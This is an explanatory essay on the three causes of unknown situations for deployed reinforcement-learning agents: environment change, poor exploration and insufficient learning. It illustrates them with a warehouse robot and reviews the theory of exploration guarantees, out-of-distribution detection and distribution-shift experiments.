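# Three causes of unknown situations for a deployed learning agent: environment change, poor exploration and insufficient learning

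## What an unknown situation is and how the three causes differ

An unknown situation is one in which a machine's training gives it no reliable basis for acting. Such situations worry engineers because a learned controller returns an output for any input, and usually nothing in the output shows that it is a guess. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the safety of learned robot control, traces unknown situations to three causes. In environment change, the world differs from the one the machine trained in. In poor exploration, the training world contains the situation, but the machine never reaches it during training. In insufficient learning, the machine reaches the situation during training but fails to learn, or to keep, what it needed.

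Haider and colleagues remark that developers could in principle find gaps in exploration and learning before release, because the situations involved exist in the training environment. Situations created by an environment change do not exist there, so developers cannot find them by searching it. This difference has large practical consequences, but the paper covers it in two sentences and offers no proof. Both theory and the results of attempts to find such gaps help show how far the claim holds.

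### How an agent learns

Most work on the subject concerns reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an introduction from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Haider worked, gives chess as an example. The agent gets a high reward for winning and a low one for losing, and nobody tells it which moves were right.

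For a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse, the state is the full condition of the warehouse at one moment, including the positions of the robot, the shelves and the people. The observation is the part of the state that the robot's sensors detect. Its actions are commands to its wheels and arm. It gains reward for each box it delivers and loses reward for each collision. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as from picking up a box to setting it down.

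The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In the simple case where the agent sees the whole state, the usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The environment has a rule of its own, p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy in small steps so as to raise the average of

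r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

That average covers the episodes the agent plays in training. A situation that never comes up in them adds nothing to the average, so training doesn't push the policy towards sensible behaviour there. The policy still outputs wheel commands, since a neural network will produce them for any camera image, but those commands depend on adjustments made for other situations.

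Developers usually train a robot like this in a simulator, where it can gather experience easily and crashes do no damage. Deployment is the period when the trained agent does its job. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call the common practice "train-then-fix" because the policy learns first and then stays frozen while the world keeps changing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked this way. What a frozen policy learned in training stays the same, whereas an agent that keeps learning during deployment can fill gaps in what it learned but can also create new ones.

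### Unfamiliar situations, unknown situations and failures

Whether a situation is unknown depends on the agent's training. If two identical robots meet a puddle in the same aisle, the one that practised on wet floors may know what to do, while the other may not.

The strictest definition that Haider and colleagues discuss treats everything the agent did not directly encounter in training as unknown. This lets a safety engineer make firm statements about the known situations, but it leaves no room for generalisation, and a robot with a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. They therefore also discuss looser definitions, under which a situation is known if it is similar to the training experience. Similarity could be measured by the distance between two states, by comparing whole episodes, or by how well a model of the training environment predicts what happens next. Similarity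 in meaning would be the most useful, but they know of no general way to measure it.

Both the strict and the loose definitions compare a situation with the record of what the agent encountered. This fits badly with insufficient learning, because an agent can encounter a situation many times and still not know what to do. Haider and colleagues use "unknown" for situations that did not occur in training, but they also list insufficient learning among the causes of the unknown, which is hard to reconcile with that usage. Defining the unknown by what the agent learned in training, rather than by what it encountered, removes the conflict, but nobody can then tell from a log file whether a situation is unknown.

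Being in an unknown situation is different from failing. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, froze the policy, and ran 100 episodes in the original setting and 100 in each of five altered ones. The arm succeeded 99 times in the original setting, 89 with the box near the edge of the table, 82 with a box twenty times heavier, 56 with a sphere in place of the box, 44 with a box that slid along by itself, and 14 with a box twice as large in each dimension. It had met none of these alterations before, yet it coped fairly well with two of them, and it failed once in the setting it had trained in.

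Whether the heavy box is an unknown situation depends on how reliable the job needs the arm to be. In the same experiment, the arm dropped the heavy box from more than ten centimetres in 30 episodes. Only 18 episodes ended in failure, so at least 12 of those counted as successes included a drop, which may be acceptable if the parcels contain towels.

Guessing from appearances which new objects an agent can handle does not work well either. In Fraunhofer's illustration, an agent that has learned to stack cubes can manage a bigger cube but not a sphere. In the measurements two years later, on a different task, the bigger box reduced performance far more than the sphere did. The illustration was not a prediction, but most people would probably also have expected the sphere to be harder.

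Some failures come from randomness in the environment rather than missing knowledge. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of information and shrinks with more data, and the randomness of the environment itself, which more data does not reduce. If one box in a thousand has a loose bottom, the robot will sometimes spill the contents however well it has trained.

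### The glass door and the two spills

An example of environment change is a glass door that the warehouse's owner installs across an aisle a month after the robot enters service. The simulator contained no glass, so the robot would never have encountered the door there, however long it trained. The aisle may look as open as before to the robot's camera. Given the same observation, the command to drive forward used to move the robot one metre and now causes a collision.

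Now suppose the simulator does contain oil spills on the floor, but generates one only once every 10,000 episodes on average. If the developers train the robot for 10,000 episodes, there is about a 37% chance that it never encounters a spill. In that case, the robot is deployed without having encountered a situation its simulator could have generated, which is poor exploration.

Poor exploration can result from the agent's own habits as well as from rarity. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an explore–exploit dilemma, in which an agent that has found a good course of action can stick to it or try another that may be better or may be harmful. A robot that finds a decent route in its first hours and keeps to it will learn nothing about the aisles it avoids, even if they are ordinary. If a fallen shelf later blocks the usual route, the robot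 will have to take one of those unfamiliar aisles.

The last cause is insufficient learning, which includes both forgetting and limited capacity. In this version of the example, the robot encountered spills early in its training and learned to steer round them. It then trained on dry floors for a long time, and the adjustments that made it faster there overwrote what it had learned about wet floors, so the network no longer reacts to oil. This is catastrophic forgetting, which *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines as a complete loss of performance when a trained model trains on data with a different distribution from the original. A network with limited capacity might never have learned about spills, because it was too small to fit everything or its representations were too coarse to tell oil from a shadow.

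Two questions sort the cases. Could the training environment have produced this situation? And did training reach it?

| Situation in deployment | Could the training environment have produced it? | Did training reach it? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | No | No | Environment change |
| Spill that never came up in training | Yes | No | Poor exploration |
| Spill that the network forgot | Yes | Yes | Insufficient learning |

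Neither question involves time, so a simulator that was wrong from the start can also count as environment change. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A car that learned in it will meet its first ambulance on a real road and drive on with full confidence when it should pull over. Ambulances were on the roads before anyone wrote the simulator, but the case belongs with the glass door because the simulator could not have produced one. Haider and colleagues classify it the same way, since their first cause covers both aspects of the problem that developers left out of training and outside influences that arrive later. The name "environment change" is a little misleading for such cases, because the change is the move from the simulator to the street.

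Like the glass door, the ambulance goes undetected, because the car's learned representation doesn't include emergency vehicles. A road with an ambulance looks the same to the car as a road without one, so an environment change does not have to look new to the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as a simulator state in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the agent. They point out that no amount of simulated experience can teach an agent to act well in two situations it cannot tell apart.

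Both sorting questions have borderline cases. Whether the training environment could have produced a situation depends on its settings. If the simulator's library includes a glass door that nobody switched on, the environment as the developers ran it could not have produced one, so the answer is no. However, a developer can switch the door on in an afternoon, which is much easier than adding something nobody has modelled. Whether training reached a situation is a matter of degree. If the agent met one spill in ten million steps, the choice between blaming too little experience and blaming poor learning from it is close to a matter of taste. It seems best to count situations that training hardly ever reached under poor exploration, and to keep insufficient learning for cases where the agent had enough experience to learn from.

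### Other ways of dividing the same ground

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) separated two of the causes for machine learning in general. Training examples may come from the wrong distribution, or they may come from the right one but be missing where it has low probability. The paper's division doesn't include insufficient learning. Prashant and colleagues also use two categories, because they want one detector that catches everything. Their first category is states the agent met too rarely in training, and their second is environments that respond differently to its actions. They describe the agent as aware of the first kind of problem before deployment and unaware of the second. This is close to the remark by Haider and colleagues, but "aware" overstates it, because a robot that has never met a spill has nothing in its network that records the gap.

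*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes a three-part division much like the one here, with traffic signs as the example. A Chinese sign is outside what a car for the European market is meant to handle. A rare European sign appears in too few training images. Another sign was in the data, but the developers' choice of training settings left the model unable to recognise it. Hodge and colleagues draw the outer boundary around the conditions the designers promise to cover, which suits a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the two sorting questions, the boundary is what the training environment could produce. A European car has to cope with ambulances, so Hodge and colleagues would attribute the missing ambulance to a gap in the data, whereas under the sorting questions it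 is an environment change. The training environment is the more useful boundary for deciding where to search.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) had a different purpose for their list in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a video-streaming system to switch to a simple, well-tried rule whenever its learned policy became unreliable. They give three reasons why training and later experience may not match: the system trained in simulation, the finite training data missed some of the variety of real networks, or the learned policy leads the agent into states it never explored. A faulty simulation is environment change, and the other two are mostly poor exploration. Insufficient learning is not on the list, although they note that a measure of the policy's uncertainty might also detect a badly trained policy in familiar conditions. They had little need to distinguish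 the causes, because the system responds to all of them in the same way.

Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents should keep learning wherever a reward signal is still available, and they list four ways the world can change after release. The agent's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Outside forces such as seasons and ageing hardware can also change them. People can change the goals. Finally, new sequences of events can emerge that a finite training phase did not contain, which they call "emergent novelty". The first three are kinds of environment change, but emergent novelty combines different causes. It includes rare events that the agent wrongly treats as impossible, which may be poor exploration, and a world too rich for any agent to represent, which is an extreme case of limited capacity. Grouping these together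 doesn't weaken their argument, since further learning might help with all of them. It is less useful for someone deciding what to test before release, because the cases call for different work.

The most finely divided scheme is the one in Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. "Distribution shift" is the common term for any difference between the data an agent trained on and the data it meets later. They narrow it to differences that come from a changed mechanism, and they find the mechanisms by splitting the probability of a single step of interaction into factors:

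p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation and r the reward. At the start of an episode, each factor has its own mechanism, and each can change while the others stay the same. In the warehouse, someone moves the charging dock, so the robot starts its runs from a new place. A scratch on the lens alters the camera's images. Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, which slightly changes the robot's choices. Worn tyres make the robot slide further when it brakes. Management introduces a penalty for late boxes. Distinguishing these changes helps developers avoid overstating their results. A developer who has tested a method only against scratched lenses has not shown that it can handle worn tyres, and should not call it robust in general.

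Nearly all of this subdivides environment change. Wibowo and colleagues say that a gap between an agent's data and the states it later visits is not a shift under their definition if every mechanism stayed the same, which excludes poor exploration. The compressed network is hard to place because the warehouse is the same and training covered it, so the sorting questions point to insufficient learning, yet the network learned well and the loss came afterwards. Wibowo and colleagues also separate a mismatch between training and deployment, such as the missing ambulance, from a change during operation, such as a door that appears after a month of service. That distinction matters for measuring how an agent recovers, but it doesn't affect whether a search of the simulator could have found the problem.

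A shift in this sense can also occur without an environment change as the sorting questions define it. Suppose a supplier switches to leakier bottles and spills go from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 100. The switch changes both a mechanism and the distribution. But the simulator could always have produced a spill, so a robot that has never encountered one is unprepared because of poor exploration, and a search before release could have revealed this.

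Haider and colleagues call gaps in exploration and learning "known unknowns" and environment changes "unknown unknowns". Other writers use these terms differently. In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), Dusparic and Cardozo define a known unknown as something the system has not experienced but has some means of dealing with, such as calling a human, and an unknown unknown as something that neither the system nor its designers foresaw. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) applies the phrase to states outside the agent's awareness and presents a way for the agent to extend its estimates to these states when it encounters them. The label for a glass door that the designers foresaw but had no time to model therefore depends on which definition is used.

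The term "unknown unknown" is also hard to apply in experiments. Haider and colleagues concede that their heavy boxes and spheres were, strictly speaking, no longer unknown unknowns once they had written them down, and that they had no other way to run a test. Any experiment on environment change has the same problem, because the experimenter has to choose the change.

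## What theory says about finding unknown situations in advance

The simplest formal test of whether an agent knows a situation is to count how often it has been there. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, built a learning algorithm called E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", on such a count. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action in it at least m times, where m is large enough that the agent's estimates of the rewards, and of where each action leads, are very probably close to the truth. The required m grows in proportion to

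(NTG/ε)⁴ · V · log(1/δ)

Here N is the number of states, T the number of steps the agent plans ahead, G the largest return it could collect over those steps, and V the variance of the rewards. The developers choose how large a shortfall in return (ε) and how high a chance of the procedure failing (δ) they will accept.

In an unknown state, E3 picks the action it has tried least there. In a known state, it uses a partial map of the known states, plus one extra state that stands for everything else, to compute two plans. One plan maximises reward on the map, and the other maximises the chance of leaving it. Kearns and Singh proved that, for any margin α, either some plan that stays on the map comes within α of the best possible return, or some plan leaves the map within T steps with probability above α/G. So by following one of its two plans, the agent either does well or learns something,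 and it can't keep finding new things forever because the number of states is finite.

A finished run of E3 leaves a list of the states it doesn't know, which is encouraging for a developer worried about poor exploration. But E3's guarantee covers only reward, so it holds even if the list is long. Kearns and Singh stress that the algorithm may never complete its map if it can get a high return without doing so. Suppose an oil spill turns up once in 10,000 episodes. Mishandling it can lower the average return by at most one ten-thousandth of the largest possible return. If the developers accept a shortfall of 1%, the robot can meet the guarantee without ever learning about oil. They could make spills matter by adding a very large penalty for skidding, but making the range of rewards 100 times wider multiplies m by at least 100 million.

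*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with the assumption that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough earns the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks reward under this assumption will either do well or reach unfamiliar places and learn about them. The number of tries that makes an action known is one more than the larger of (4NTR/ε)³ and a usually much smaller term, where R is the maximum reward and T is now the time the best policy takes to settle near its long-run average. For a warehouse floor of 100 squares, with N = 100, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 64 trillion tries of every action in every square. The theorem guarantees that the number of tries grows only polynomially, but it can still be far too large to carry out in practice.

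Both algorithms assume a finite set of states and an agent that can always tell which one it is in. Kearns and Singh concede that this may be impractical, and they leave state spaces too large for a table to future work. A robot with a camera meets neither condition. The count also fails to flag the glass door from the earlier example. The robot has driven down that aisle thousands of times, so "open aisle, drive forward" is already known, and it remains known when the door is installed.

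### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned the idea shared by E3 and R-MAX into a general standard called KWIK. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which is true. Inputs can arrive in any order, including one chosen to make the learner fail. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. One wrong answer fails the run, and the chance of a failed run must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit, which rules out a learner that always declines to answer.

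If the list of candidates is finite and observations are free of noise, a simple method meets this standard. The learner answers when all the remaining candidates agree and otherwise says "I don't know". The outcome it then observes rules out at least one candidate, so with H candidates it says "I don't know" at most H − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to see them all. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so this method says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

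Another of their examples shows how unjustified confidence produces poor exploration. An agent chooses among three routes, takes the middle one, and fits an ordinary regression to the costs it observes. The regression fits perfectly and predicts a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others, so the agent takes the middle route forever, although one of the others costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data don't determine the cost of that route, and would try it.

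However, a learner that refuses to guess may have to say "I don't know" very often. For simple rules of the form "this and this and this must all hold", a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes with n conditions, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 conditions.

The standard also depends on the true rule being among the candidates. If every candidate predicts that the aisle is open, the learner answers "open" without signaling any uncertainty, and the robot drives into the glass. Observations may eventually eliminate every candidate, which would show that the list was wrong, but the learner can give wrong answers before then. Li and colleagues left the case where the true rule is not on the list as an open problem.

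### How long rare situations stay hidden

Most developers can't check every state individually, so they run many episodes and see which situations occur. An event with probability p per episode has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of never occurring in n independent episodes. The 1-in-10,000 spill has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 episodes, a 5% chance in 30,000 and a 1% chance in 46,000. A single spill may not teach the agent much, though. If it needs ten, the developers need about 157,000 episodes to be 95% sure of getting them.

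Simulation is more likely to miss something when there are many kinds of rare event. Suppose the simulator can produce 100 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode. After 30,000 episodes, each has a 5% chance of not having appeared, so on average five of the 100 will still be unseen. A fleet that completes 100,000 episodes a day would then encounter one of those five about 50 times a day.

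The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that hasn't happened. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. By this "rule of three", if an event doesn't occur in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. It also warns that using the limit to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. For the robot, 30,000 episodes without a spill would show only that spills probably occur less than once in 10,000 episodes.

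All this assumes that the developers let events occur at their usual rate. In a simulator, a developer who thinks of oil spills can put one in every episode. Rarity is then mainly a problem for events that the simulator can produce but no developer has thought to include, such as a combination of a wet floor, a low battery and a person stepping backwards. Deliberate searches for failures, discussed later, are meant to find such events without waiting for them to occur by chance.

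### The chance that the next situation is new

The rule of three applies to one named event at a time. The Good-Turing method estimates the total probability of all events that have not yet appeared, without needing a list of them. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, according to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire). German naval operators picked three-letter sequences for the Enigma cipher machine from a book, which they tended to open at the same creased pages. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that they had used the current sequence before. His colleague I. J. Good later published the analysis.

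The estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the share of the sample made up of things that occurred exactly once. Suppose the developers freeze the robot's policy, run 10,000 episodes, and file each under the most unusual thing that happened in it. If 60 of the categories contain a single episode, the estimated chance that the next episode belongs to a new category is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. This works because only those 60 episodes have a category that appears nowhere else in the log, so each of them would have been new if it had come last.

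McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate is off by at most 1/n on average, where n is the sample size. The estimate from a single log can be off by more. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) found that the worst-case expected squared error lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 10,000 episodes, the typical error is then about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.6% in the example. The error for a log like this one is probably much smaller, since a count of 60 usually fluctuates by about eight, but it depends on the unknown distribution. McAllester and Schapire also proved an upper limit that holds for any distribution. This limit is looser still, putting the chance of a new category below 9.8% with 95% confidence.

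The method requires someone to sort the episodes into categories, and the result depends on how they do it. If every distinct camera image counts as its own category, nearly every category occurs only once and the estimate is close to 100%. The method also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Episodes recorded while the policy was still changing don't fit that assumption, which is why the developers in the example froze the policy. Deployment in a changed world doesn't fit it either. The 0.6% covers what the simulator has not yet produced, and doesn't account for changes to the real warehouse, such as the owner installing a glass door.

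### Two worlds that no test can tell apart

Haider and colleagues left out the proof that searching the training environment can't reveal an environment change, but a short argument supplies it. Imagine two possible deployment worlds, A and B, that are identical in everything the training environment can produce. They differ in one situation outside it, where the right action is "go" in A and "stop" in B.

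1. A test in training consists of running the agent in the training environment and examining the results. Those results depend on the agent, the environment and chance.
2. The training environment is the same whether A or B is coming. Every test therefore has the same probabilities of each result in both cases.
3. Whatever the developers do in response to the tests, including retraining the agent, they are equally likely to do in both cases. The policy they release has the same probability q of choosing "go" in the disputed situation.
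4. The policy is wrong with probability at least 1 − q in world A and q in world B. One of these is at least one half.

More testing doesn't help, because no step depends on how many tests there are. A cleverer training method doesn't help for the same reason.

If the two worlds instead differ about something the training environment can produce, such as whether a robot skids on oil, the simulator must be right about one of them and wrong about the other. A test that reaches the simulated spill will show what the agent does there. If a spill occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes, about 30,000 episodes give a 95% chance of reaching one. If it occurs in 1 in 10 billion, the developers would need about 30 billion episodes for the same chance. That number is finite, whereas no number of episodes would be enough for an environment change, but it is so large that the practical difference almost disappears.

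The argument is close to true by definition, since a search of the simulator finds only what the simulator contains. It assumes that the developers have no other source of information, but someone who has read the building plans may know that a glass door is coming. It also assumes that "go" and "stop" are the only choices. If halting and calling a person is acceptable in both worlds, an agent that does this in every unfamiliar situation is safe in both. But the agent has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, and it may miss the glass door because the door looks like an open aisle.

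### Impossibility theorems and what they assume

The nearest published results concern classification, where a learner labels inputs and takes no actions. In domain adaptation, the learner trains on data from one source and has to perform on data from another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) gave the learner more information than the robot's developers have in the two-worlds argument. The learner gets labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment, as if the developers had camera footage from the customer's warehouse but no record of which aisles were safe.

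Ben-David and colleagues examined three assumptions used to justify training a classifier on one distribution of inputs and deploying it on another. The first is that an input's correct label stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. The second is that the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, and the third is that a single classifier, from a family the learner knows, does well on both. They proved that if the learner has no labelled examples from deployment, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

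Their simplest example uses evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and deployment uses only the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The correct label of each point never changes, so covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the training points as of the deployment points, so the distributions are similar by the measure they use. Yet the classifier that does best in training is wrong about nearly every deployment input. Ben-David and colleagues add that the two sets of points need not be completely separate, because giving each missing point a very small probability leaves the result unchanged. The example then becomes one of extreme rarity, which again makes environment change and poor exploration less distinct.

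Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a classifier that suits both settings together limit the error. Developers can estimate the similarity from unlabelled footage, but they can't check whether a classifier suits both settings without the correct labels from deployment. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from deployment, so footage from the customer's site has provable value.

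An agent that can't learn the right action in advance might still learn to notice that something is unfamiliar. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. Their learner trains only on familiar data, then must classify familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. As the training data grow, its error must approach the lowest achievable level, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

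Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones across all distributions. This covers the ambulance that the car can't distinguish from an empty road, since one input can't be both flagged and left alone. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for classifiers built from standard fully connected neural networks if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images do form a finite set, but a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels already has about 10^24,000 possible values, so a guarantee about what happens as data accumulate has little practical value. Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learned under narrower conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to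 work everywhere.

Some of the pessimism comes from using a strict definition of learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. However, a developer relying on it may still not know whether the data collected so far are enough for a particular warehouse.

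These results all concern the worst case, and they assume that inputs are drawn independently, whereas each step of a robot's run depends on earlier ones. They rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a typical environment change will make a typical agent fail. Agents often cope, as the robot arm did with a much heavier box.

### When developers can list the possible changes

The two-worlds argument takes the training environment as given, but developers can enlarge it. If they know that warehouses sometimes have glass doors, they can add doors of varying width, position and tint to the simulator. Training can then produce a glass door, and if the agent never meets one, the cause is poor exploration. R-MAX similarly accounts for possible changes in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz designed it for games against an opponent who may change tactics at any time, and its guarantee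 still holds because the opponent always chooses from a fixed list of moves.

Even after developers list the possible changes, searching them can take a huge number of episodes. Suppose they give the simulator ten settings with ten values each, which makes 10 billion combinations. If the robot fails whenever two particular settings take particular values, one random combination in 100 triggers the failure, and about 300 episodes give a 95% chance of finding it. If the robot fails only when all ten settings take particular values, the same chance requires about 30 billion episodes. How well an enlarged simulator works therefore depends a good deal on whether real failures involve only a few settings, which can't be determined from theory.

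Every simulator leaves something out, however large it is, and the two-worlds argument applies to whatever is missing. Developers can sometimes estimate how much is missing, but not from the simulator itself. Suppose they survey 200 randomly chosen warehouses and record the most unusual fixture in each. If 14 of those fixtures are each recorded in only one warehouse, the Good-Turing estimate is a 7% chance that the next warehouse's most unusual fixture will be absent from the survey. This estimate covers fixtures nobody has modelled, but it doesn't identify them, and it holds only if next year's customers resemble this year's.

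Sometimes a change in the environment affects only how often a familiar event happens, as with the leakier bottles. Searching the simulator can reveal that the robot handles oil badly, but not that spills have risen from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 100. Suppose the robot mishandles one spill in 20. Over 100,000 episodes, it would average half a failure at the old rate (10 spills) and 50 failures at the new rate (1,000 spills). A developer who found the flaw before the switch would have been right to tolerate it then, but that judgment would be badly wrong afterwards. Reporting the failure rate per spill is safer, because it stays at 5% as long as oil behaves the same way, and each customer can multiply it by the number of spills they expect.

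### A world larger than the agent

Insufficient learning is a different problem, because an agent can visit a state many times and still not know what to do there. E3 and R-MAX avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every state, which a neural network doesn't do. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the full state of the world or store the right action for every state, so it has to approximate. The hypothesis is about which problems matter in practice, and it fits a city street better than noughts and crosses.

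If the agent's network has K possible internal states and the training environment can produce more than K situations, at least two situations must share a state. This is often harmless, since a robot can treat two brown boxes alike, but it matters when the situations require different actions.

Suppose a robot's network represents an oil spill and a shadow in the same way, and 1% of these dark patches in training are oil. The robot loses 10 points for driving over oil, none for driving over a shadow, and 1 point for stopping at either. Driving on loses 0.1 points on average, so a perfectly trained policy drives over every dark patch, including every spill. More training won't change this, because no policy can do better while the network can't tell the two apart. If oil later makes up more than 10% of dark patches, stopping becomes the better choice, but the frozen policy will keep driving.

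The agent would have visited this shared representation many times, so a visit count would class it as known. But the simulator's records distinguish oil from shadow, because the simulator had to generate one or the other. A developer who sorts test episodes by those records will see that the robot fails on oil. The car that misses ambulances has the same defect in its network, but its simulator has no record of ambulances to sort by. This is probably the clearest case for the claim that developers can find insufficient learning in advance but can't find environment change. They do have to sort by the right property, though, and they are unlikely to sort by one like the colour of the floor paint until it has caused a problem.

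Catastrophic forgetting also makes visit counts misleading, because the count stays high after the network has lost what it learned from those visits. In R-MAX, by contrast, a table entry doesn't change once the agent has filled it in.

### Learning about new states on arrival

If training never covers everything in the world, the agent could learn about new states as it meets them. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* models this mathematically. The agent starts with value estimates for only some of the states. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state and gives it the average value of the states it already had, because it knows nothing more specific. It then refines the estimate by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The limit grows more slowly than the number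 of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of states is finite, and the agent never forgets a state. A "homeland condition" requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one, so that the average serves as an optimistic starting value. The strongest assumption is that any action in any state can lead to any other state in a single step, with at least some minimum probability. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and a 5% chance of failure, that minimum is about 0.4%, so the world can't have more than 244 states. Under these conditions the agent will very probably have visited every state within the first 100 episodes. A spill that occurs once in 10,000 episodes is far too rare to meet the minimum.

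The environment's rules also stay fixed throughout the model, so every state the agent discovers was reachable from the start. By the two sorting questions, the model's "unknown unknowns" are therefore cases of poor exploration. The model doesn't cover environment change, such as a glass door installed after a month. The agent must also recognise a new state as new, and it loses reward each time it learns from one. That may be acceptable if the robot loses a few seconds in a strange aisle and starts its next episode undamaged, but it is harder to accept if the robot learns by colliding with a person.

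## Experiments that change the environment after training

Researchers run experiments to measure how much an ordinary change harms an ordinary agent, because worst-case theorems don't show this. They train an agent in a simulator, change one thing about the simulator, and record how the agent's performance changes. For the warehouse robot, they would deliberately install the glass door and count the collisions.

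When researchers change the environment, they can freeze the policy or let it keep learning. With a frozen policy, they can measure how far performance drops. If the policy keeps learning, they can also measure how long the agent takes to recover and what level of performance it finally reaches. The December 2024 dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* uses "resilience" for the drop without further learning and "adaptive efficiency" for the number of steps the agent needs to relearn.

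This design isolates environment change because the same trained agent runs in two environments that differ in one respect. Gaps in its exploration or learning are present in both, so they can't explain a difference in the results by themselves, though a change can make an old gap matter more, as the leakier bottles did. If the agent keeps learning, the researchers also need to keep copies running in the original environment, since its performance would have changed anyway.

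The weakness of these experiments is that their conclusions depend on which change the experimenter picks. The robot arm from the first section performed fairly well with a much heavier box but usually failed with a bigger one, so a researcher who had tried only the heavy box would have concluded that the arm was robust.

### Changing one part at a time

Wibowo and colleagues studied whether an agent that withstands one kind of change also withstands the others. They compared changes to the five parts of their scheme: starting state, observation, execution of actions, dynamics (how the world responds) and reward.

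They began with other researchers' tests of frozen policies. In one, a policy trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, scored 5,751 when controlling a simulated running robot. Random noise on its sensor readings cut the score to 901, while noise of the same numerical size on its motor commands cut it to 3,790. The two disturbances may not be equally severe, so this doesn't prove that sensors matter more.

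Which method performs better can depend on what changes in the environment. PIE-G and SGQN, two methods for learning from camera images, each trained a simulated robot hand to a success rate of nearly 90%. After a large change of colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After a large change of camera position, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. Changes to the same part of the environment can also have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues classify altered weather and unfamiliar road layouts as changes to the starting state, but a driving agent that scored about 90 in training scored 98 in mildly altered weather and 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts.

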